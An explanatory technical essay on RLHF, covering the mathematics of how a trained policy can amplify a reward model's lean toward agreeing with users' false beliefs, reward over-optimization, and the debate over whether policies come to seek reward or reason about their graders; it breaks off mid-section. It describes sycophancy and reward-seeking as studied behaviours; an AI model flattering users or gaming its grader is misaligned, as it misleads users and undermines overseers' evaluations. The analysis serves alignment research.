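# Why a policy trained against a reward model may generalize differently from that reward model

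## The two models and what it means for each to generalize

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on tasks where people can recognize a good answer but cannot write a rule for scoring one. It involves two models. The reward model learns from human comparisons to give any prompt and response a score that predicts how much raters would like the response. The policy is the language model that writes responses, and reinforcement learning changes its weights so that its responses earn higher scores. After training, developers release only the policy, which answers new prompts without the reward model.

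The policy and the reward model are separate networks. They learn from different data by different methods, and this shapes how they come to differ on new cases. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, call the reward model, the policy and the evaluations of the finished system "numerically decoupled", meaning that a good score for one does not guarantee a good score for another.

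### From comparisons to scores

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked labelers to pick the best of four continuations of a text rather than rate each one, because people had trouble giving consistent absolute ratings. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a general assistant, InstructGPT. Their labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairs, and the reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts.

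A reward model usually starts life as a language model. Engineers remove the final layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. Training then adjusts the weights so that the preferred response in each pair gets the higher number. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, links scores to choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A score difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 0.2 gives 55%, and 2.2 gives 90%. Only the difference between scores affects the probability, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing, and a score of 3 has no meaning on its own.

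These models match labelers' choices about as often as labelers match each other's. The InstructGPT reward models matched 72.4% of the choices made by the labelers who supplied their training data and 69.6% of those made by other labelers. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

Developers also use other graders (a grader is whatever scores the policy's output). Some prompt a language model to act as judge, and many run automatic checks on mathematics and code. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a recipe that uses a trained reward model for general helpfulness and automatic checks for mathematics and programming, where the reward model's scores were less reliable.

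### From scores to behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts from a base policy, typically a pretrained model that has already had some training on example answers. In each step, the policy receives a prompt and generates a response by sampling one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The reward model takes the prompt and the whole response and outputs a score. The learning algorithm compares this score with the usual score for responses to that prompt, then makes the response's tokens slightly more probable if the score is higher than usual and slightly less probable if it is lower. The updated policy then generates the next batch of responses. Training only on responses that the current policy generates is called on-policy sampling.

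The InstructGPT team ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so the reward model scored every response. That model had 6 billion parameters, and the largest policy trained against it had 175 billion.

The reward model scores responses but never acts. In RLHF it "plays the role of the environment", as Lambert puts it in *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training. The policy receives one number per sampled response. It has no access to the reward model's weights, the features that produced a score, or the scores of responses it did not sample. If the policy never writes a certain kind of answer during training, the reward model's rating of that answer has no direct effect, even if it would be the highest of all. In some setups, the reward model's weights also have a small influence on training. The InstructGPT team used them to initialize the critic, a helper network that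 estimates the usual score. But the critic only affects the size and direction of updates. It does not write responses, and developers do not release it.

Most RLHF recipes add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty lowers a response's reward when the policy makes that response much more probable than the base policy would. The lighter the penalty, the further the policy can move from the base policy toward producing only high-scoring responses. According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty keeps the output varied and keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are valid. In their style tasks, where labelers judged only style, it also kept the text coherent.

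That last reason matters because the reward model must also generalize. It learned from responses that earlier policies wrote but must score responses from the current one. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a drifting policy reaches responses that the reward model scores inaccurately, and optimization amplifies the errors. However, Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of the same course that several 2026 recipes for agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, drop the penalty. Lambert also notes that verifiable rewards, common in reasoning recipes, are much less prone to this kind of exploitation than reward models.

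### A user with a false belief

Suppose a user in Europe writes, "It's hotter in summer because the Earth is closer to the Sun, isn't it?" This is false, because seasons come from the tilt of the Earth's axis, and the Earth is farthest from the Sun in early July. One answer agrees and elaborates, while another politely corrects the user. Suppose 55 raters in 100 prefer the answer that agrees, so a reward model that fits those raters exactly will score that answer 0.2 higher than the correction. Suppose also that the base policy, before any reinforcement learning, agrees with the user in 3 samples out of 10.

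The numbers are invented, but a slight lean of this kind is realistic. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable the answers were in three public datasets of human comparisons. Ties in agreeableness were the most common outcome, but where the answers differed, the paper's figures imply that raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment. These figures combine true and false claims, and the lean was often strongest where the user was right. For invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, raters in Chatbot Arena favoured agreement by 23 percentage points, while those in Community Alignment slightly favoured answers without it.

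Reward models also lean toward agreeing with the user on a minority of prompts. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took questions in which the user suggests or insists on something wrong, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The seasons question represents a prompt in that group.

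A reward model can favor different things on different prompts because the comparisons it is trained on support more than one pattern. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, but that truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a dataset full of users who are right can reward agreement for good reason and still teach the reward model a broad link between agreement and reward.

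### Goodness-tracking, rater-seeking and reward-seeking

Goodness-tracking and rater-seeking models differ in cases where raters would misjudge what is correct or helpful. In those cases, a goodness-tracking model follows what is actually correct or helpful, while a rater-seeking model follows what raters would approve. When raters prefer the correct answer, both patterns give the same result, so high accuracy on ordinary comparisons is weak evidence about either.

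Both terms describe which answer a model scores higher or writes, without implying a motive, so they apply to both reward models and policies. On the seasons question, a reward model is rater-seeking if it gives the agreeing answer the higher score, and a policy is rater-seeking if it writes that answer.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has an internal representation of its grader and its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what that grader rewards. Only a policy can be reward-seeking in this sense, because a reward model takes no actions for such a belief to influence. Højmark and colleagues stress that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing reward at all, so a policy may or may not be reward-seeking.

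Two policies might both agree with a user that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer. One agrees out of habit, because training strengthened a tendency to agree. The other agrees because it represents a grader and believes that the grader likes agreement. Both are rater-seeking, and nobody could tell them apart on this prompt. If both came to believe that the grader checks facts, the habitual policy would go on agreeing, but the reward-seeking policy would start to correct the user, and its output would be goodness-tracking for as long as it held that belief. Reward-seeking therefore determines what the answer depends on, but not the answer itself. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given set of inputs, because a policy might rely on habits in casual chat and reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training.

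### The question, and how to test it

The policy generalizes differently from the reward model if, on new prompts, it gives responses other than those the reward model would score highest. If the reward model would score agreement higher on the seasons question but the policy corrects the user, the policy's generalization tracks goodness more closely than the reward model's. If the reward model would favour the correction but the policy agrees with the user, the reward model's generalization tracks goodness more closely.

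Over-optimization is a separate problem that is easily confused with this one. Lambert's *Lecture 9* explains that an over-optimized policy gets better at earning high scores from the reward model, even on held-out prompts, while becoming less useful. The policy's behavior still matches what the reward model scores highly, but neither matches the intended goal. Lambert's main example is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which would validate nearly anything a user said and which OpenAI withdrew within days. A reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had outweighed the primary signals. On that account, the policy followed its reward too closely. Sycophancy alone therefore doesn't show that a policy has generalized differently from its reward model, because one also has to know how the reward model would have scored the alternatives.

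A simple test is to check whether the answer the reward model scores higher in a pair is also the one the policy makes more probable. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, ran a version of this test using human preferences instead of reward model scores. Most of the preference-tuned models they examined ranked the preferred answer higher less than 60% of the time. For Llama 2 7B Chat, which had gone through RLHF, the figure was 53% on one dataset after a correction for length, where perfect optimization would typically have given about 97%. These models are now old and small, but the test still calls for caution because a raw probability reflects everything the base policy learned about wording and length. A policy can therefore rank a pair "wrongly" because its base policy did, even if training pushed in the right direction.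 Measuring how far training raised each answer's probability instead isolates the effect of the reward. Chen and colleagues preferred the raw ranking because users receive samples from the policy itself.

A more demanding test compares the policy's behaviour with what exact optimization predicts. A formula gives the behaviour of a perfect optimizer from the base policy's probabilities, the reward model's scores and the strength of the KL penalty. For the seasons question, we could use it to calculate how far above 3 in 10 the rate of agreement should rise. Any other rate would need another explanation. Ziegler and colleagues made this kind of comparison on a toy problem, with a small model and a sentiment classifier as the reward. After 2 million samples the policy's reward was well below the estimated optimum, and further training closed most of the gap. They measured average reward on the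 kind of text the policy had trained on, so the result shows that optimization can come close to the optimum there, but not whether it does so on new kinds of prompt.

Best-of-N sampling is a benchmark that takes less compute. It draws N responses from the base policy, scores them all with the reward model, and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing any weights. Because the reward model scores responses to the new prompt directly, the selected response is the one it rates highest among answers the base policy would actually write. A trained policy has to answer the same prompt using what it retained from training. If it agrees with the user far more often than best-of-N selection of comparable strength would, the reward model's scores on that prompt don't explain the extra agreement.

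Neither comparison can show why a policy agrees. Finding out requires changing the policy's beliefs about its grader and watching its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues did this by fine-tuning copies of a model on documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards. For the seasons question, one copy would learn that the grader rewards agreement and the other that it rewards correction. If the first copy then agrees and the second corrects, the policy is reward-seeking, at least on prompts like this one. If both copies keep agreeing, the policy may still be thoroughly rater-seeking, but out of habit.

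## What exact optimization would pass on from the reward model

The benchmark for measuring how a policy differs from its reward model is the formula for a perfect optimizer, which has unlimited compute and a network that can represent any policy.

### The tilted policy

For each prompt x, KL-regularized training looks for the policy π with the highest value of

(average reward of π's responses) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ base)

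The number β is the tilt strength. A small β makes it expensive to move away from the base policy, and a large β makes it cheap. (Many papers use the letter β for the penalty's coefficient, which is 1/β here.) The policy that maximizes this quantity is

policy(y|x) = base(y|x) × exp(β r(x,y)) / Z(x)

Here base(y|x) is the base policy's probability of giving response y to prompt x, and r(x,y) is the reward model's score for that response. The exponential turns the score into a positive weight, which grows by a factor of about 2.7 each time β r rises by 1. Z(x) is the average of these weights over the base policy's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this formula and notes that the reward tilts the base policy rather than replacing it.

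Shapira and colleagues give a compact proof. For any policy π, the objective equals

(1/β) log Z(x) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ tilted policy)

The first term is the same for every π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the tilted policy is the best one.

For any two answers A and B, Z(x) cancels:

policy(A) / policy(B) = base(A) / base(B) × exp(β (r(A) − r(B)))

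Training therefore multiplies the base policy's odds of writing one answer rather than another by a factor that depends only on the difference in their scores. If two correct proofs both score 1 and the base policy writes the first nine times as often as the second, exact optimization keeps the ratio at nine to one. If the base policy never writes a certain answer, the trained policy won't write it either, whatever its score.

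### Reading the reward back from the policy

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x,y) = (1/β) log [policy(y|x) / base(y|x)] + (1/β) log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. The second depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) turned this identity into a training method. The method puts the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry model and fits the policy to human comparisons, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

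The identity also lets us compare a trained policy with the reward model. Any policy that gives some probability to everything its base policy might write is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, however the policy was produced. We can therefore calculate how much higher a trained policy's implicit reward is for agreement than for correction, and compare that gap with the gap in the reward model's scores. If the gaps match, the policy has learned the preference between those two responses that exact optimization against the reward model would produce.

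*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that the implicit reward is undefined for responses that the base policy never produces and poorly calibrated for those it rarely produces. Calculating the implicit reward also requires a value for β, so when a recipe has no KL penalty, the reward's absolute size means little and only its pattern across answers is informative.

### One reward model, three policies

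For the seasons question, with its score gap of 0.2 and a base policy that agrees 30% of the time, exact optimization with a tilt strength of β = 1 raises agreement to 34%. With β = 10, it raises agreement to 76%, even though barely more than half of raters share the preference. Both strengths fall within the range that researchers use. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, trained models with penalty coefficients of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, which correspond to tilt strengths of 10, 2 and 1.

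Now suppose the reward model favors agreement more strongly on a false belief, scoring agreement at 1.0 and correction at 0.5. That gap corresponds to about 62 in 100 raters preferring agreement. Three developers train different base policies against this reward model.

| Base policy agrees | After exact optimization, β = 2 | After exact optimization, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% |
| 20% | 40% | 97% |
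| 60% | 80% | over 99% |

With β = 2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7 in every row. The implicit reward gap is 0.5 for all three policies, the same as the reward model's gap. Yet the first policy corrects the user 97% of the time, while the third agrees 80% of the time.

This complicates the simple definition of generalizing differently. On this prompt, the first policy nearly always writes the better answer, even though its reward model scores that answer lower. Training worked as expected, and the whole difference comes from the base policy, which already tended to correct people. The base policy can also make the trained policy behave worse than the reward model's scores would suggest. If the reward model favoured correction by 0.5 and the base policy agreed 90% of the time, exact optimization with β = 2 would leave a policy that still agreed 77% of the time. A finding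 that a policy behaves better or worse than its reward model's scores suggest is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the base policy behaved.

Xiao and colleagues stress that a better reward model would not remove this effect. Even when the scores represent human preferences perfectly, the policy's preference between two answers is the base policy's preference multiplied by the reward model's and rescaled. It matches the raters' split only if β is 1 and the base policy gives both answers equal probability. They regard the mismatch as a bias and propose a different penalty that favours varied output and reproduces the raters' proportions at its optimum. In their experiments with Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the average divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's was 2.23 under the standard penalty and 1.57 under a practical version of theirs.

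Matching the raters' proportions may not be desirable. Rafailov and colleagues observe that a model should be able to recognize a misconception that half of people hold, but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. A policy that reproduced the raters' split on the seasons question would agree with the user 55% of the time.

The base policy's preferences may even count twice. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators tend to favour responses to which base models assign higher probability, even between answers matched on correctness. A perfectly estimated reward would include this preference, and the formula would then multiply its effect by the base policy's probabilities, which already favour the same responses.

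### When a behaviour becomes more common

Shapira and colleagues use the formula to work out which behaviours training will amplify. Let g be any measurable feature of a response, such as 1 if it endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Their first theorem gives the change in the average of g between the base policy and the exact optimum:

change in g = Cov(g, exp(β r)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the base policy's responses to the prompt. It is positive when responses with a high g tend to carry a high weight. To derive the formula, note that the optimum's average of g is the base policy's average of g × exp(β r), divided by Z. Since Z is the base policy's average of exp(β r), subtracting the base policy's average of g leaves the covariance divided by Z. For the base policy that agrees 20% of the time, with β = 2, the covariance is 0.75 and Z is 3.65, so the rise is 20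 percentage points, as in the table.

Every quantity on the right-hand side comes from the base policy and the reward model, so a developer could in principle estimate the change before training by sampling from the base policy and scoring the samples.

For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the result becomes

change in rate = p (1 − p) (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the base policy's rate of the behaviour, m₁ is the average of exp(β r) among responses that show it, and m₀ is the same average among responses that don't. The sign of m₁ − m₀ decides the direction. The factor p(1 − p) shrinks toward zero when the base policy almost always or almost never shows the behaviour, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base policy confident in its own knowledge is largely immune to amplification. That protection holds only while the tilt is moderate. In the table, a base policy that agreed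 1% of the time ends at 2.7% with β = 2 but at 60% with β = 10.

When β is small, exp(β r) is close to 1 + β r, and the change is approximately β × Cov(g, r). A present-or-absent behaviour then becomes more common if responses with it score higher on average than responses without it, and less common if they score lower. The approximation is already rough at β = 2, where it predicts a rise of 16 percentage points for the 20% policy and the exact rise is 20.

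Under a strong tilt, the policy can shift away from the type of response with the higher average score, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring responses. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the remaining 5%, which are exceptionally clear and tactful, score 3. Agreement has a much higher average score. From a base rate of 20%, exact optimization with β = 1 raises agreement to 26%, but β = 2 cuts it to 8% because the few excellent corrections now get most of the weight. Similarly, a few very high-scoring flattering answers can shift the policy toward agreement on a prompt where corrections score higher on average. A developer who checks only the average gap could misjudge which way a heavily optimized policy will shift.

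### Best-of-N sampling

A similar theorem covers best-of-N sampling:

change in g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Here U is the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than the given one. This result describes the sampling procedure exactly, assuming no ties, whereas the formula for reinforcement learning describes an optimum that training only approximates. The theorem also shows that best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores. If every agreeing answer scored higher than every correction, best-of-4 would return an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the four draws agreed. If the base policy agrees 20% of the time, that would happen 59% of the time, whether the gap in scores is 0.01 or 5. With a gap of 0.01, the tilted policy would barely differ from the base policy.

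When best-of-N stands in for exact optimization, N must therefore be chosen carefully. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reinforcement learning moves much further from the base policy than best-of-N does for the same gain. It advises against comparing the two methods by their KL divergence from the base policy, although equalizing that divergence is the natural way to choose N. For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N−1)/N, or about 6 for N = 1,000. The methods looked more alike when matched on the reward model's score.

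### From raters to reward gaps

Optimization can amplify a bias toward agreement but cannot create one, so Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to the comparisons used to train the reward model. They take pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the user, convert the raters' preference for the agreeing answer in each pair into log-odds, and average the results. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters and data are unlimited, this average equals the reward model's mean score for the agreeing answers minus its mean score for the correcting ones. If the fit is only approximate, the agreeing answers still have the higher mean score whenever the average log-odds is positive and larger than the fitting error.

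Averaging log-odds can give a different result from counting wins. If 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time, agreeing answers win 54% of all comparisons. But their average log-odds of winning is slightly negative, so the reward model scores corrections higher on average. The rater percentages in published preference data are therefore only a rough guide to which answers a reward model will score higher.

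Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, without testing it, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may hold the misconception.

The theorems apply to more than agreement. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) apply the same reasoning to raters under sustained strain, who might come to favour a particular emotional tone. If many raters shifted in the same direction, more labels would not average the shift away, and optimization could amplify it. This is a hypothesis, and they have no data on it yet.

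### How common the gaps are and whether they predict drift

Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favoured agreement on roughly 30–40% of prompts, using question sets such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA with up to 1,000 questions in each variant. In some prompts, the user tentatively suggested an answer. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure, and the reward models favoured agreement on slightly more of these prompts. The share was similar for three public reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

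These figures may partly reflect style. The team generated equal numbers of agreeing and correcting answers, using one system prompt to make the model support the user's view and another to make it put accuracy first. The supportive answers may have sounded warmer or more assured, and the team did not control for length or tone. Because the split was equal by design, the 30–40% describes the reward models' scoring and does not measure how often a policy would agree.

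A second experiment tested whether the gaps predict the direction of drift. The team divided the prompts by the sign of the average gap, then applied best-of-N to a separate instruction-tuned model based on Llama 3. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the gap favoured agreement, and less often where it favoured correction. Some of this is almost guaranteed, because the same reward model defined the groups and picked the answers. The result is still informative because the gaps were measured on answers one model was instructed to write, yet they predicted the drift in answers another model wrote without such instructions.

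There is less evidence for reinforcement learning itself. A version of the same Llama model trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, agreed with users' mistakes more often than the version before that training. This comparison covers the full set of prompts, so it is consistent with the theory but doesn't test whether the gap on a given prompt predicts the drift on that prompt. The team also didn't compare the size of the drift with the size the formula gives, a comparison needed to detect a policy that generalizes differently from its reward model.

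### A penalty for agreement

The formula also yields a correction. Shapira and colleagues looked for the policy closest to the ordinary optimum, in KL divergence, among those that agree with a false belief no more often than the base policy does. The answer is the exact optimum for a modified reward, which subtracts a fixed amount λ from every agreeing response to a prompt that contains a false belief:

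λ = (1/β) log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative

In the example with scores of 1.0 and 0.5, λ is 0.5. Subtracting it from the score for agreement makes agreement and correction score equally, so the three policies return to their base rates of 1%, 20% and 60%. The third policy still agrees more often than not, because the penalty stops training from adding sycophancy but doesn't remove what was already in the base policy. The penalty preserves the reward model's ranking within each group, so the policy still learns to prefer a clear correction to a muddled one.

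Calculating λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single value that keeps the average rate of agreement steady across all such prompts. Both versions need a detector that recognizes agreement, including implied agreement, and optimization may lead the policy to exploit the detector's mistakes. The team did not train a model with the penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and found less sycophancy under best-of-N.

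### Weak penalties

As β grows, the tilted policy puts more of its probability on the highest-scoring response. With no penalty, the optimal policy always gives that response. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a response that 51% of raters prefer, which an unpenalized optimizer would produce 100% of the time.

Such collapse comes from the objective itself. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximizing expected reward, which the KL term only counteracts. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* finds that under common settings, including weak penalties, the target distribution itself tends to be concentrated. A policy that gives one stock answer to every user with a false belief may therefore have been optimized correctly for its objective.

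Real optimizers can also fail to reach the ideal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that mark each response as valid or invalid. The ideal policy would discard the invalid responses and keep the base policy's ranking of the rest. If the network cannot represent that policy and the penalty is weak, training tends to settle on a handful of valid responses, with less variety than the ideal policy would have.

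Training without a KL penalty, as several developers did in 2026, does not necessarily bring the policy to the single highest-scoring response, because training stops at some point. Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty had much the same effect on true quality as stopping earlier, although they warned that this might depend on their settings. A short run without a penalty may therefore resemble a run with a moderate tilt, but the recipe gives no value for β, so the formula is a looser benchmark.

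### Amplification and over-optimization

In the examples of agreement above, the reward model correctly predicts the raters' preferences. It scores agreement higher because more raters prefer it, so the policy agrees more often. Over-optimization, as Gao and colleagues measured it, depends on errors in the reward model, because it occurs when the policy finds responses that the reward model scores highly but the source of the labels does not.

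To avoid the cost of human labels, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which were used to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Policies were then optimized against these smaller models. As optimization continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell. Larger reward models and more comparisons made the fall later or smaller. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one of 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the base policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same curve in methods that train on comparisons directly, so the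 effect does not require a separate reward model.

The tilted-policy formula can produce this pattern without any failure of optimization. Suppose the base policy writes an odd response once in 1,000 tries, and the reward model wrongly gives it a score of 5 while every other response gets a 1. With β = 0.5, the odd response remains below 1% of output. With β = 2, it makes up 75%. Mild optimization therefore mostly produces real improvements, but stronger optimization can make a rare, wrongly scored response dominate the output.

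In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the achievable gain in true reward depends on the amount of data. Using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, they found that this gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed from the base policy. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the base policy brings no reliable gain. More data raises that limit very slowly, since doubling the achievable gain requires quadrupling log M.

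More or better comparisons of the same kind would reduce over-optimization but not amplification, because a more accurate reward model would reproduce the raters' preference for agreement more faithfully. Over-optimization in this narrow sense also makes raters like the finished policy's answers less than those from earlier in training, whereas amplification makes them like the answers more. The harm from amplification is therefore visible only when the answers are checked against the facts.

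Lambert's main example of over-optimization is the sycophantic GPT-4o update. By Lambert's account, users in A/B tests preferred the new model, while expert testers thought it felt off. That fits amplification better than it fits a policy exploiting the reward model to earn high scores for responses its users would have rejected.

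## Whether a policy takes reward as its goal

Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce a policy that takes reward as its goal, though people often describe it that way because training pushes the policy toward responses that earn more reward. A policy that did aim at the reward model's score would try to match the reward model's preferences on new prompts too, whereas one that learned something else could depart from them as soon as the prompts changed.

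Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. The definition concerns only choices, so an agent can meet it without representing its grader, which reward-seeking requires. Turner claims that reinforcement learning does not in general produce reward optimizers. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly without building a model of the environment to plan with. PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, is one of these methods.

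### Where the score enters the update

After the policy samples a response y to a prompt x, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, changes the weights by

η × (R(x,y) − b(x)) × ∇ log policy(y|x)

The last factor is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the response's log-probability fastest. R is the reward, which in RLHF is the reward model's score minus any KL penalty. The baseline b estimates the usual reward, R − b is the advantage, and η sets the step size. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that subtracting a baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average.

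In a policy-gradient update, the reward model's score enters only as part of a single number that multiplies the gradient of the policy's own log-probability. Neither that number nor the gradient contains any information about how the reward model computed the score.

*Back to Basics* (2024) treats the whole response as a single action because the reward model scores only complete responses. Every token therefore gets the same multiplier. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a more general form, with a separate advantage for each token. PPO also limits how far the policy can move on one batch of samples, but *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) notes that PPO's update reduces to the ordinary policy gradient when the samples are on-policy.

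In the earlier seasons question, agreement scores 0.2, correction scores 0, and the policy agrees 30% of the time. The baseline is the average reward, 0.06. In this simplified example, training can adjust only the log-odds of agreeing. If the policy samples agreement, the advantage is 0.14 and the gradient is 0.7, so the push on the log-odds is +0.098. If it samples the correction, the advantage is −0.06 and the gradient is −0.3, so the push is +0.018. Both samples move the policy toward agreement, with an average push of +0.042. The arithmetic would be the same if the reward model had given the extra 0.2 for a warm tone.

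### The premises of Turner's argument

Turner starts from this mechanical role of reward as a multiplier on an update, and adds that the update acts on whatever network is already there. Turner imagines a person training a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash in a bin. While the robot does this, its network is probably processing the trash, the bin and the movements of its arm, and the updates strengthen those computations. If thoughts about the button had helped to produce the action, the updates could strengthen them too, but the formula doesn't require such thoughts. Suppose the robot works in a blue room. Turner asks why anyone should expect it to think "putting trash away leads to reward" rather than "putting trash away leads to a blue wall".

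Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, but withdrew this as a general statement in November 2022. In the revised essay, Turner writes that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The correction matters because a gradient update changes the weights in whatever way raises the probability of a rewarded response, and some of those changes may strengthen computations that played little part in producing it.

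Training on reward also favours anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours "reach red objects" just as strongly as "get reward". Agents in the video game CoinRun failed in this way when experimenters moved the coin. High reward in training is therefore weak evidence that a policy aims at reward, since a policy that aims at something else can earn just as much.

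Some reinforcement learning algorithms are proven to find the reward-maximizing policy. Turner replies that these proofs assume more thorough exploration than real agents carry out. For example, suppose the base policy would write a nonsense string once in a billion responses, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 4 points above everything else. With β = 10, the tilted policy, which is the exact optimum, writes the string almost every time. But a training run that draws a million samples from the base policy has about a 0.1% chance of producing the string, and its score has no effect on training until the policy samples it.

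### Whether training would find reward-seeking anyway

In the comments on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that policies which choose actions because they expect reward will tend to outperform policies that try to complete the task, so gradient descent should find the reward-seeking policies over time. The mathematics partly supports this. Averaged over samples, the policy-gradient update points in the direction that raises expected reward fastest, so training climbs toward higher reward even though each step uses the score only as a multiplier. Another commenter, Richard Ngo, suggested distinguishing the algorithm's optimization target from the policy's. Expected reward is the algorithm's target, and the dispute is about whether it also becomes the policy's.

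Wei Dai described how a policy might come to take reward as its goal. A curious agent that can see its reward notices it, wonders whether to increase it, and at first decides not to. A slight change toward "yes" would earn more reward, so training makes that change. Quintin Pope replied that policy-gradient algorithms don't look ahead like this. If the agent never tries "yes", training has no sample in which that choice earned more reward.

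How much training strengthens a policy's reasoning about its grader depends heavily on how often the policy already reasons this way and on whether doing so earns a higher score. Suppose a fraction q of its responses contain such reasoning, and those responses score g higher on average. By the same calculation as for agreement, the average push on the log-odds of such reasoning is q(1 − q)g. If q is zero, there is no push. If q is 0.001 and g is 0.2, the push is about 0.0002, roughly 200 times weaker than the push toward agreement in the seasons example. It grows as the reasoning becomes more common. The calculation assumes that training can adjust this reasoning separately from other behaviours. In a real network, many behaviours share weights, so an update that strengthens one can make another more common, even one the policy has never sampled.

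Developers add another layer of selection by trying many algorithms and settings and keeping the ones that achieve high reward, so they may find ways past the limits of any single training run. Turner responds to selection arguments in general by pointing to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced humans who mostly pursue other things. This shows that selection for reward doesn't guarantee a reward optimizer, but it gives little evidence of how likely one is.

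Developers' choice of training tasks also affects which habits correlate with reward. Agreeing with the user may be rewarded in casual chat, but it won't make a program pass its tests. As the tasks become more varied, fewer simple habits are rewarded on all of them, while "do what the grader rewards" still works. Turner acknowledges that a broad mix of tasks may reinforce reasoning about reward across many tasks, while each task-specific habit is reinforced by only a few, but adds that the same training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities.

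### A learning algorithm inside the policy

According to the meta-learning objection, Turner's description of the update is correct but does not limit what the policy can become. A simple training algorithm can produce a network that runs its own, different learning algorithm, and that inner algorithm may pursue reward.

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a small recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, on a gambling problem with two slot-machine arms. Each arm had its own probability of paying out, which stayed fixed during an episode of 100 pulls and changed at the start of the next. At each pull, the network received its previous action, the reward for that action and the pull number. The team trained it for 20,000 episodes with an actor-critic method, a kind of policy gradient with a learned baseline, then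 froze the weights and tested it on 300 new episodes.

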